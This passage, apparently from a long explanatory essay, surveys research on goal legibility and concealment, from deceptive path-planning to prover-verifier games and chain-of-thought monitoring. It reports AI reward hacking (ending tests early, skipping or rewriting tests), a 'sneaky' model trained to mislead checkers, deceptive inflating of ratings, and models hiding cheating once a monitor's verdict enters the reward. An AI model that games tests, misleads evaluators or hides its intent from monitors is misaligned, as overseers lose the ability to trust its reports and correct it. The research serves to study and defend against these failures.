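The sum is over Alice's possible actions, and the average is over goals and positions. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, one on the left and one on the right. If Alice always steps towards her goal, her habit is half left and half right, and each step carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, enough to identify the goal. If she always steps up, whatever her goal, each step carries 0 bits. If she steps towards her goal 75% of the time and away from it 25% of the time, each step carries about 0.19 bits. She is rewarded for revealing this information when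 β is positive and penalised when it is negative.

The researchers first tried this on a five-by-five grid with the goals in the top corners. With a positive β, Alice usually moved sideways at once, so her first step revealed the goal. With a negative β, she went up as far as she could before turning. Hiding the goal did not reduce her reward, because both routes were equally short. The researchers then stopped Alice's training and trained Bob to follow her. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal if she had learned to hide it than if she had learned to share it. When β was zero, the results fell in between but closer to those for sharing, because Alice still revealed much of her goal as a by-product of pursuing it.

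In a second game, Alice could pick up either a key to one door or a master key that opened both. Fetching the master key took longer but hid which door she wanted. In about half of the training runs with a negative β, she learned to fetch the master key, giving up some reward to hide her goal.

Strouse and colleagues stress that Alice has no model of Bob. Their method is still consistent with the argument's first premise, that deliberate legibility requires an observer model, because the quantity I measures what an ideal observer who knows how Alice behaves under each goal could infer. This observer model comes from Alice's own habits and not from anything about Bob, so I gives an upper limit on what he could work out. If I is zero, nobody watching her actions can do better than chance, but Bob may still fail to decode the signal when I is high.

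Alice can use this method to hide her goal, but not to make Bob believe something false. If she always set off towards the wrong corner, she would reveal a full bit of information about her goal, because Bob could infer that she wanted the other corner. A robot arm that always feints reveals its target in much the same way. To mislead Bob, Alice would need to know what mistakes he in particular tends to make.

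### Planning for friends and enemies

Real observers often miss part of what an agent does. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes an observer who receives a signal after each action, but different actions can produce the same signal. A sensor might register that a gripper has lifted a block, but not which block. The observer keeps track of every situation that fits the signals so far.

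A legible plan leaves the observer with at most j possible goals, and an obfuscated plan leaves at least k. The same search algorithm finds both kinds of plan, with changes only to the test for an acceptable plan and the estimate that guides the search. The search favours plans that also seem to lead to decoy goals when the aim is to hide the real goal, and avoids such plans when the aim is to disclose it.

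They demonstrated this with a kitchen robot that had to add sugar to a cup while a person watched. To be legible, the robot asked the person to pass a container labelled "sugar", which also drew their attention to what it was doing. To hide the ingredient, it distracted the person by asking them to stir, then poured sugar from an unlabelled container. The researchers suggest that the first plan would suit a household user and the second a company protecting a recipe. The request to stir is a pretext, though, so the robot does more than withhold information.

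Hiding a goal tended to take more steps than disclosing it. In a set of problems about stacking blocks, the obfuscated plans averaged 9.3 signals and the legible ones 6.9, partly because the obfuscated plans included actions that served only to waste time. The planner found no legible plan for 3 of the 15 block problems, although it could obfuscate the goal in those problems. Even a cooperative agent may be unable to make its goal clear if the observer's sensors are poor enough.

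Sometimes a friend and an enemy are watching at once, as when a footballer feints to fool an opponent while signalling to a teammate. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a truck that will deliver two packages out of four. Two of the four come from factory A and two from factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The friend can read barcodes that identify the factory, while the enemy cannot tell the packages apart. Loading one package from each factory leaves the friend with four possible pairs, but loading both from A lets the friend identify the pair while the enemy still has all six to consider.

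The researchers score a plan by taking the number of goals the enemy considers possible, subtracting the number the friend considers possible, and dividing by the total number of goals minus one. Loading one package from each factory scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4, and loading both from A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum. If all the goals are equally likely beforehand, a plan that leaves the enemy with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j gives the enemy at most a 1/k chance of guessing correctly and the friend at least a 1/j chance. In three sets of more complex problems, the average scores were only 0.24 to 0.36, so the plans usually fell well short of revealing the goal to the friend while hiding it completely from the enemy.

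The method works only if the two observers have different sensors and the planner knows what both can detect. It leaves the enemy uncertain but does not convince them of anything false. Even so, it shows that legibility depends on the observer. An agent may be clear to its user but opaque to an inspector who sees different evidence.

### Routes that reveal their destination late

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina study journeys across a map. They call using a decoy "simulation" ("showing the false") and staying ambiguous "dissimulation" ("hiding the real"). A step is truthful if the real goal is then the most probable one, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the point after which every step is truthful.

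They also work out how late that point can come. Suppose the shortest route from the start to the real goal has length a, the shortest route from the start to the decoy has length b, and the two goals are c apart. Take a point on the direct route between the goals, at a distance r from the real one. An observer who infers goals from extra travel, as the arm's modelled observer does, will find the two goals equally probable when r − a = (c − r) − b. Solving for r gives:

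r = (a + c − b) / 2

In the earlier example of two goals above a starting point, a and b are both 5 and c is 6, so r is 3. Whatever route the agent takes, such an observer will favour the real goal once the agent is less than 3 units from it. If the goals were 2 units apart and still equally far from the start, the agent could keep up the deception until it was 1 unit from the real goal. Whoever arranges the space can therefore force an agent to disclose its goal earlier by moving the possible goals further apart.

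Masters and Sardina compared five kinds of route on 50 problems from video game maps, each with three extra possible goals. The table shows the percentage of routes that were deceptive at each stage, measured along the part of the route before this limit.

| Route | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the real goal | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Via the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
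| Via the latest possible deceptive point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, favouring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding all truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going via the decoy made the journey 74% longer than the shortest path. Avoiding truthful steps added only 15% and was just as deceptive by this measure. It might also work better on people, because they would realise the decoy was not the goal when they saw the agent pass through it.

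The planner chose the shortest paths without considering an observer, yet halfway to the limit, 40% of them still counted as deceptive. The definition counts every step at which the real goal is not the clear favourite, so it also covers an ordinary traveller who hasn't yet reached the fork in the road. Learning the destination late is therefore little reason, by itself, to conclude that the traveller was hiding it.

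*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) describes a planner that can either exaggerate movement towards a decoy or keep the agent's goal ambiguous. One setting represents how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. A small departure from the shortest route misleads an observer who expects near-perfect efficiency, but the agent has to go closer to the decoy if the observer expects less. If the observer expects the agent to wander at random, its route can neither inform nor mislead them, so the planner takes the shortest path.

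They tested the planner on 320 people, who each saw part of a route through a grid with obstacles and guessed its destination. Their exaggerated route produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the method Dragan and colleagues had used for the robot arm. That method changes a path gradually, so it can miss better routes around obstacles. Going via the decoy also worked well in this test.

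In a second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, going via the nearest decoy gave the same route as the shortest path and fooled significantly fewer people than the new planner. The method used for the robot arm did about as well as the new planner on people's first guesses, but the new planner was significantly better at keeping the true goal out of their first two guesses.

Savas and colleagues also planned routes through Manhattan using real travel times. When the agent needed an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes, it took a shortest route, because it had no time for a feint. With 40 minutes, it first crossed the city towards the decoy. A known deadline therefore helps an observer just as a known battery limit does.

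### An observer that learns

Masters and Sardina assume an observer who sees the agent once and does not expect deception. Cao and colleagues had simulated agents cross a map 400 times while a neural network predicted which of five goals they were heading for. The researchers first trained the network on shortest paths. In each round, it received the first 40% to 60% of the route and gave each goal a probability. The researchers then trained it on the complete route and the true goal, so that it would give that goal a higher probability the next time it received a similar route.

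The agent adapted too. After each round, it received the observer's probabilities, and its reward was higher when the observer had given the true goal a low probability. An agent that adapts only in this way is always responding to an observer that has since improved, so it falls further behind. Cao and colleagues added a slower adjustment that, every two rounds, changed the starting point for the agent's quick adjustments to one meant to still work after further rounds of learning.

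Their planner kept the observer's belief in the true goal lower than any alternative did throughout the 400 rounds, though its routes were slightly longer. Its routes also became more varied over time, while the routes of the agent that made only quick adjustments stayed similar. In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. The agent using the new planner was the hardest to catch, but the pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience.

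The reason the planner did better is less clear. The proof that it anticipates the observer relies on second-order terms, which describe how one round of learning affects the next. The researchers left some of these terms out of the version they ran, to save computation. The planner may therefore have anticipated the observer less than the theory suggests, and its advantage may have come partly from more varied routes.

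Both sides also received unusually good feedback. The observer always learned the true goal, whereas someone monitoring a secretive agent might never learn it. The agent always saw the observer's probabilities, which a real monitor could hide.

### Concealment from the person an assistant serves

People often have good reasons for wanting an agent to conceal its goal. Masters and Sardina describe a convoy whose destination an assassin wants to know, and Savas and colleagues mention a delivery drone protecting itself from attack. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that even the timing of keystrokes can reveal a password. In these cases, the agent conceals something from an outsider on behalf of the people it serves. An assistant that conceals something from its own user is harder to justify.

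Researchers study this relationship through assistance games, in which a person and a machine share the same reward but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it, for example by watching what she does. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) examine games in which the person and the machine each see only part of the world. They note that training a model on people's ratings can be seen as a way to solve such a game. They also cite a proof by Lang and colleagues (2024) that this training can lead to "deceptive inflating" and "overjustification" when the raters see only part of what happened.

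Deceptive inflating means making work look better than it is. Suppose a job with an error is worth 4 points and one without is worth 10, but the evaluator sees only a summary. If the model leaves the error out of the summary, its rating may rise from 4 to 10 although the work is no better. Overjustification means spending too much effort to show that good work is good. Suppose a job is worth 10, but a cautious evaluator who cannot check it rates it 7. If the model spends 1 point's worth of effort on an unnecessary report that raises the rating to 9, training will favour the report even though the person is worse off. Both can happen without anyone programming an observer model, because the ratings already reflect how evaluators form their beliefs.

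In both examples, the model learns to get better ratings at the person's expense. Emmons and colleagues study an assistant that fully shares the person's goals. They call an action observation-interfering if the assistant could have produced the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward while giving the person strictly more information. They prove that even an optimal assistant must sometimes take such actions, including when the person also acts optimally.

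Suppose a commuter can take a northern or a southern train line. The northern line is 10 minutes faster on half of all days, and a board at the station shows which line is faster. On one day in five, regardless of which line is faster, the northern line closes midway, and anyone on it arrives an hour later than by the southern line. Only the assistant knows when this will happen. It cannot send messages, but it can switch off the board.

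If the assistant always leaves the board on, the commuter should ignore it and go south. On days when it recommends the northern line, taking that line would save her 10 minutes four times in five and delay her by 60 minutes one time in five, an average loss of 4 minutes. If the assistant instead switches off the board whenever the northern line is going to close, and the commuter knows this, she can follow the board when it is on and go south when it is off. She saves 10 minutes on 40% of days and never gets stuck.

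Each time the assistant switches off the board, it withholds information from the commuter. But the overall pattern tells her about closures, which matter more to her. Emmons and colleagues use this distinction between individual actions and the overall pattern to reconcile their result with the classic theorem that extra information cannot make a single rational decision-maker worse off. They prove that an optimal solution always exists in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even if some of its individual actions do.

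Communicating this way can still deprive the person of useful information. If there were two southern lines, switching off the board would also hide which of them was faster. In experiments, Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant had a stronger reason to interfere when it had more private information to communicate.

They find two other reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere. One is to learn what the person wants. If the pears in a bowl are visibly bruised, her choice of an apple reveals little about which fruit she prefers, so an assistant might learn more by hiding the bruises. This reason disappears if she can simply tell the assistant her preferences. The other is that people make mistakes. If someone chooses less well when she has all the information, an assistant may help by showing her less. This reason is the hardest to distinguish from manipulation, because it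 depends on the assistant being right about when she is better off not knowing.

Therefore, neither concealment nor legibility alone proves whether a planner's aims are good or bad, but the circumstances can make one explanation more likely. For example, switching off the board would be harder to excuse if the assistant could have sent the commuter a message about the closure.

The effect of interference also depends on whether the person knows how the assistant generally behaves. Emmons and colleagues show that someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she thinks are 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Interference may leave her less certain, but it does not systematically mislead her, which is why they call it interference rather than deception. She does not need to know the exact policy, as long as she starts with well-calibrated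 beliefs about which policy the assistant might be following. A commuter who knows nothing about the arrangement, however, may assume that the board is broken and take the northern line on the day it closes. Few users are likely to know a trained model's policy this well, and a model that withholds something may be their only source for an explanation.

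## A helpful writer and a misleading writer trained against the same checker

A user who cannot check a model's work often has little to go on except the model's explanation. One remedy is to train models to write explanations that someone less capable can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with school mathematics problems in an early experiment at OpenAI, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model to help a checker and also to mislead it.

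In this research, a solution is legible if people accept it when it is correct and similar-looking wrong solutions don't fool them. This definition is stricter than the one in robotics because it requires that a deceiver would struggle to imitate the solution. A robot's reach can be legible even if a deceptive robot could begin with the same movement.

### The writers and the checker

The game uses two models to fill three roles. A small model, the checker (the paper's "verifier"), reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. A large model writes the solutions, and an instruction tells it which of two roles to play. The helpful writer ("helpful prover") earns reward for correct solutions that convince the checker, and the misleading writer ("sneaky prover") for wrong solutions that convince it. Both models come from the GPT-4 family. According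 to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the large model's initial training took about 1,000 times as much computation as the checker's.

The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak but trusted party examines the claims of a powerful, untrusted one. A good arrangement is complete, meaning that the helpful writer always produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them, and sound, meaning that the checker rejects every wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game's stable outcomes have both properties if the writers can produce any solution and always respond to the checker as well as possible. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so the researchers aimed only for an approximation.

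### One round of training

The researchers split the problems in half, so that the writers and the checker never trained on the same ones. Each round starts with the checker, which learns to score correct solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem. Its training raises this quantity:

log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

V is the checker's score, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. That probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when the correct solution scores 2 points higher. A small penalty keeps the scores centred on zero.

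The writers then train against this checker. For each problem and role, the model writes a batch of solutions. V′ is a solution's score minus the average score of its batch, and it determines the reward:

| Solution | Reward for the helpful writer | Reward for the misleading writer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an above-average score | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −V′ | V′ |
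| Any other solution | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the helpful writer produces four solutions that the checker scores 3, 1, 0 and −2, an average of 0.5. The most convincing one earns 2.5 if it is correct and −2.5 if it is wrong. The next earns 0.5 or −0.5, and the last two earn −1 even if they are correct. So a correct but unconvincing solution can earn less than a wrong one that is slightly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues put persuasion ahead of correctness because training went better that way. They only had to reverse a sign to turn the helpful writer's reward into the misleading writer's, much as a programmer could make the robot arm deceptive by changing how it scored its paths.

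At the end of the round, the researchers reset both models to their starting state. They keep only the solutions and add them, marked correct or wrong, to the checker's next set of training examples. A trick that fooled the last checker is then unlikely to fool the new one, so the misleading writer has to find another.

The researchers also tried a simpler reward, which gave a writer the checker's score if the solution suited its role and a fixed penalty otherwise. This worked less well, probably because the two writers quickly developed different styles and the checker could learn to recognise the style instead of finding mistakes. With the main reward, a very small model could tell the two writers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last, when the surface of a solution gave almost no clue to which writer had produced it.

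### Training for correct answers alone

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model without a checker, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its writing became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People with 45 seconds to judge a solution were slower and less accurate than they had been with the starting model's solutions, making nearly twice as many errors according to OpenAI's summary. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. The starting model was readable because it had learned from human-written mathematics, and the new reward did nothing to preserve that readability.

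Later studies suggest that this is common but not inevitable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate written solutions. Other models then tried to guess each trained model's answer from part of its reasoning. Two models' reasoning became harder to follow after training on rewards. The third model could solve many of the problems before training, and its reasoning stayed about as easy to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that models drift into unusual language when they have to discover new ways of solving a task, though three small models are limited evidence.

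Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models parts of 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 larger models and measured how much the traces helped. The most accurate of the 12 ranked second to last in usefulness, but two of the four most accurate ranked first and third. The overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness was only −0.39.

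### How people judged the two writers

In the main human study, 75 paid raters had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether the whole solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. They received no feedback on their answers. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so always answering "correct" would have been right half the time. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four raters who did no better than chance and reported 15,983 judgements.

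This study covered the helpful writer, the model trained only for correct answers and the starting model. The result for the misleading writer comes from a smaller pilot.

| Solutions from | Raters | Time limit | Raters' accuracy as training went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only for correct answers | 75 | 45 seconds | Fell |
| Helpful writer | 75 | 45 seconds | Rose, ending level with the starting model |
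| Misleading writer | 10 | 1 minute | Fell from a comparatively high level |

People also judged the helpful writer's solutions faster in later rounds. Their judgments ended up about as accurate as they had been with the starting model, so the training preserved but did not improve legibility as the model got better at mathematics.

The evidence about the misleading writer is weaker. The pilot raters saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Tiredness could explain the fall, but practice should have made the raters better at spotting errors.

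The solutions did become subtler. When GPT-4 assessed them in small portions, it still found a bad portion in the typical wrong solution, but the other portions improved from round to round. One early solution that scored well with the checker discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. A later one correctly calculated that three rooms needed enough paint to cover 1,150 square feet, but then divided by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps, including rounding up, followed correctly from 3.25, so the flatmates' bill was for four cans instead of three.

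Neither writer trained on human judgements. The model learned what convinced a small language model, and what it learned seems to have worked on people too. It therefore learned its observer model from a stand-in for its human readers, and that observer model may have been good enough both to inform them and to mislead them.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found clearer evidence of this double use in conversation. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for the right or the wrong answer to two-option quiz questions, while the quiz takers earned money for being right. People chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Part of this gap presumably reflects what people already knew, but the model improved their accuracy in the first case and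 reduced it in the second. Human persuaders, who were paid for success, got people to choose the wrong answer only 35.4% of the time.

### Using the misleading writer to improve the checker

These results support the weak conclusion that legibility alone is no evidence of honesty. The same network produced both kinds of solution, and by the last round a simple test of style could hardly distinguish them. The strong conclusion also requires that no independent check would expose a deceptive agent. The experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because the checker learned to catch the misleading writer from examples that writer supplied. People in the robot games also learned from being tricked, but the checker can learn before anyone relies on it.

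To measure the improvement, Kirchner and colleagues trained new misleading writers against the checkers from each round, using three rewards. The new writers generally needed more training to beat checkers from later rounds. When the checker was a hundredth of the writer's size, measured by the computation used in initial training, after the initial round none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that these tests are far from complete, so a more determined attacker might still succeed.

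A checker as large as the writer did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a writer can simulate the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, which would give it an unusually accurate model of its observer. A checker one ten-thousandth the size of the writer made training unstable. The researchers can't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

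*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to individual steps of reasoning. One model replaced correct steps with subtly wrong ones, and a critic tried to detect them. The winner of each contest gained a point and the loser lost one. During training, the critic's accuracy on a separate test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. This modest gain suggests that practice against a deliberate deceiver also helps a critic find ordinary mistakes.

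### The need for known answers

This reply depends on someone knowing which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer for every problem, and used it both to train the checker and to reward the writers. The answer key was therefore the independent check, and the checker learned to work without it only on new problems of the same kind. The researchers hope that legibility learned where answers are known will carry over to areas where they aren't, but they trained on a single set of fairly easy problems and did not test this. Chen and colleagues avoid having people label each step by counting a replacement step as wrong if a model that usually solved the problem from the original step never solves it from the new one. But they still need a known answer to tell whether the model has solved the problem.

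Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving a writer no assigned role and rewarding it only for the checker's score, whether or not its solutions were correct. In the early rounds, this training continued until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. A writer can therefore become misleading without being told to, because the checker makes mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes the same problem with human evaluators, where an imperfect reward taught models to persuade people even when the models were wrong. Rewarding correctness had fewer side effects, though people's approval of the answers rose only slightly or even fell.

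People too need known answers to learn whom to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a model that argued either only for correct answers or only for wrong ones. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, people could not tell from the arguments which kind of model they had. They relied on the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, with no statistically significant difference in how persuasive the two models were.

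A checker might depend less on an answer key if it could ask questions. In the OpenAI game, the writer sends one message and the checker decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this format has theoretical weaknesses and proposes exchanges over several rounds, which in theory let a weak checker verify a wider range of claims. In a test reported in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions for up to 12 rounds against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told of the deception. The smaller model accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when the larger model was also told that its opponent was weaker and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These rates are low for a checker with no special training, but the deceiver had no special training either, and a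 writer trained against this checker might deceive it much more often.

### The cost in accuracy

The helpful writer solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026) put the original figures at 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. According to OpenAI's summary, the method achieved half the improvement that came from rewarding correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax and suggest that it may be avoidable if one model solves the problem and another makes the solution easier to check.

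Kim and Lee tested this with smaller, openly available models. Their version of the original method reached 22.3% accuracy, against 57.0% for a model trained only on correctness. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite that model's solutions for a checker without changing the answers, and accuracy barely changed, at 56.9%. Their version differed from OpenAI's in several ways, including the models and the training algorithm, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much accuracy was lost in the original experiment. The translator's result is better evidence that the loss of accuracy is avoidable.

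Kim and Lee did no human study, so we don't know whether the translations were easier for people to check. One of their examples gives reason to doubt it. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. After eight rounds, the honest and misleading translations are almost identical until the last line. Both work out 42 and 126, but the honest one then gives the correct total of 168 without showing the addition, while the misleading one gives 126 without explaining why.

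Sullivan and Koller argue that some trade-off between readability and reward is unavoidable. They prove that limiting how far a model drifts from human language also limits the reward it can earn. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model can drift just by giving correct answers more reliably than people do. The proof therefore doesn't show that the reasoning itself has to become unreadable.

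A translated solution may help a reader check an answer, but it doesn't reveal how the first model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit, since they define legibility by whether a reader can verify the solution, however the model arrived at it. They also see an advantage in leaving the original reasoning alone, because optimisation pressure on it might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

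## What happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward

The year after Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested whether pressure on a reasoning trace leads a model to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), they first used one language model to monitor another's reasoning trace for cheating. When they then made the monitor's verdict part of a model's reward, much of the cheating continued, but the traces looked innocent.

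### Catching cheats by reading the trace

The monitored model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, a relative of o1 and o3-mini, and was still in training. It added features to existing software by viewing and editing files, and wrote out its reasoning between steps. It earned its reward if the finished code passed unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of the software's behaviour.

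During training, the model soon found two ways to pass without doing the work. A bug let it end the test program before all the tests had run and still get a pass. It also found a way to make the testing software skip tests. Both hacks worked on almost any task, so the reward reinforced them until they affected nearly every training environment. The researchers had to patch the bugs by hand. Other hacks worked on only one problem. Once, the model found a compiled copy of the reference solution among its files and converted it back into readable code. Another time, the tests for an optimisation program happened to require a score of zero, so the model made every score zero.

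The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker programmer than the model it monitored, and the researchers used the first instructions they tried. To measure how well it did, they needed to know which attempts involved cheating, which is usually hard to establish. But the two widespread hacks left recognisable traces in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a simple text search. The table shows the share of these hacks that the monitor caught.

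| What the monitor read | Ending the tests early | Skipping tests | Both hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

About 77% of the monitor's alarms matched one of the two hacks when it could read the trace, against 81% when it couldn't, so the improvement didn't come from flagging everything. Some of the remaining alarms probably concerned other kinds of cheating. In two of the misses that Baker and colleagues describe, the monitor identified the behaviour but judged it acceptable. In one case the model had also written some working code, and in the other the monitor took the skipped tests to cover optional features. A much smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini, caught only 12% of the hacks, though it often gave no verdict.

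The 95% figure covers two hacks that the researchers already knew about. They had come across few others that the monitor missed, but they hadn't looked systematically. They also report that reading traces works less well for simpler tricks, such as special formatting that fools an automated scorer, which a model can pick up without deliberate planning. Still, the gap between 60% and 95% is large, and nobody had trained the model to disclose its hacks in the traces.

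### Putting the monitor into the reward

In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar coding tasks. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. To measure cheating without relying on the trace, the researchers undid any changes to the tests and ran the code again. If the code had passed before and now failed, they counted the attempt as cheating. This measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code, but editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

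The researchers again used GPT-4o as the monitor, but this time they showed it only the trace, not the actions, to study the effect of training pressure on the trace alone.

One agent earned its reward just by passing the tests. It cheated more and more over time, but so openly that the monitor caught almost every case by the middle of training. A second agent earned its reward only if its code passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm.

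The second agent produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call "a fairly high rate", and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical case, the agent's trace contained some reasonable ideas for repairing the code, but the agent then rewrote a test so that it would pass regardless. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for general readers, concludes that penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and makes models hide their intent.

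The researchers also tested the monitor as a filter on finished solutions, outside training. For each problem, they drew up to 32 solutions from an agent, stopping when the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the agent trained without it, and no more accepted cheats. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted cheats began to rise quickly, while the other agent's stayed rare. But by the middle of training, the agent trained without the monitor cheated so often and so openly that the monitor frequently rejected all 32 attempts. The developer would then have no solution to use, but would know that cheating was the reason.

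This cheating was crude and, as OpenAI points out, escaped notice only because the monitor couldn't see the edits. A monitor that also read the model's actions would presumably notice a test that no longer tested anything. More elaborate cheats, such as building a fake version of an entire software library, may also require the model to write out a plan, which makes them harder to hide. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

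### Why silence pays

An agent can learn to hide its cheating without planning to deceive the monitor. The task reward depends on what the agent does and the penalty depends on what it writes, so cheating without mentioning it earns the reward and avoids the penalty.

Suppose that honest attempts at a task pass the tests 40% of the time and cheating always passes. The monitor raises a false alarm on 10% of honest attempts. It catches 95% of cheats when the plan appears in the trace, but only 5% when it doesn't. An attempt earns 1 if it passes without an alarm and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are then:

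| Attempt | Reward for passing the tests | Reward for passing without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Cheating, with the plan in the trace | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheating, with no plan in the trace | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If the reward depends only on the tests, cheating gets a higher reward than honest work, whatever the agent writes. When the monitor's verdict also counts, honest work gets a higher reward than an announced cheat, but a much lower one than an unannounced cheat. An agent that announces nine in ten of its cheats gets an average reward of 0.14 for cheating, well below the 0.36 for honest work, so training pushes it towards honest work. This would explain the early gains. If more than about a third of its cheats are unannounced, cheating has the higher average reward.

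However, training favors unannounced cheating from the beginning, even before that point. It compares individual attempts, and those that cheat without saying so score better than the alternatives. So the agent can become more honest overall while disclosing less of the cheating that remains.

Some of the early improvement may also come from how language models generate text. Baker and colleagues suggest that once a model has written that a task seems hard and that it might skip some tests, skipping them becomes the more natural continuation. Training it not to write such passages could therefore prevent some of the cheating that would have followed. This helps only with cheats that depend on the written thought. If the model can edit the test without writing about it first, the training only removes evidence of the cheating.

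### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep traces monitorable. In their experiment, the agent whose reward included the monitor's verdict on its trace solved more problems honestly, and a developer who leaves the trace out of the reward forgoes that gain. Kirchner and colleagues' legibility tax was the accuracy lost by training a model to be readable, whereas the monitorability tax comes from not training the trace at all.

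Developers have other reasons to put pressure on reasoning traces. Long traces are expensive to generate, so shortening them saves money. Companies may also want to show the reasoning to users, in which case it has to follow the same content rules as the model's other output. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the trace for users, which leaves the original unrestricted. There is no similarly easy substitute for lower running costs or better performance, so a developer who left traces alone would have to give up some of those gains.

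Baker and colleagues think it may be safer to leave reasoning traces unrestricted, because developers may not notice when training against a monitor begins to make the traces misleading. If developers could measure cheating directly, they could train against the monitor for a while and stop at that point. The researchers accept that this would produce a more capable agent that was just as safe. But they could detect the change in their own experiment only because they had deliberately included a way to cheat that they knew how to detect. On more complex tasks, developers may have no such measure. OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on the traces of advanced models and advises "extreme caution" even with light pressure.

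Baker and colleagues write that, in the worst case, fully obfuscated traces would put developers back where they were before reasoning models, when they had to rely on a model's outputs and internal activity. That may be slightly optimistic, because a developer who still trusts a misleading trace could be worse off than one who has no trace.

These findings also complicate the case for rewarding good reasoning steps rather than results alone. Many researchers had favoured this approach because a model judged only by results may reach them by bad means, and the research organisation Ought described supervising the process as "safety by construction". The argument assumes that the scored reasoning produces the action. If the model can act independently of that reasoning, the reward may make the text look better without changing the behaviour.

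Avoiding all pressure may not be possible. While training OpenAI's advanced model, the researchers used the monitor's alarms to decide which bugs to patch first. Hacks that left no sign in the trace were less likely to be patched, so training could keep reinforcing them, even though the monitor was never part of the reward. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that this had happened, but they consider the pressure real, though slight.

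### Traces can mislead without pressure from a monitor

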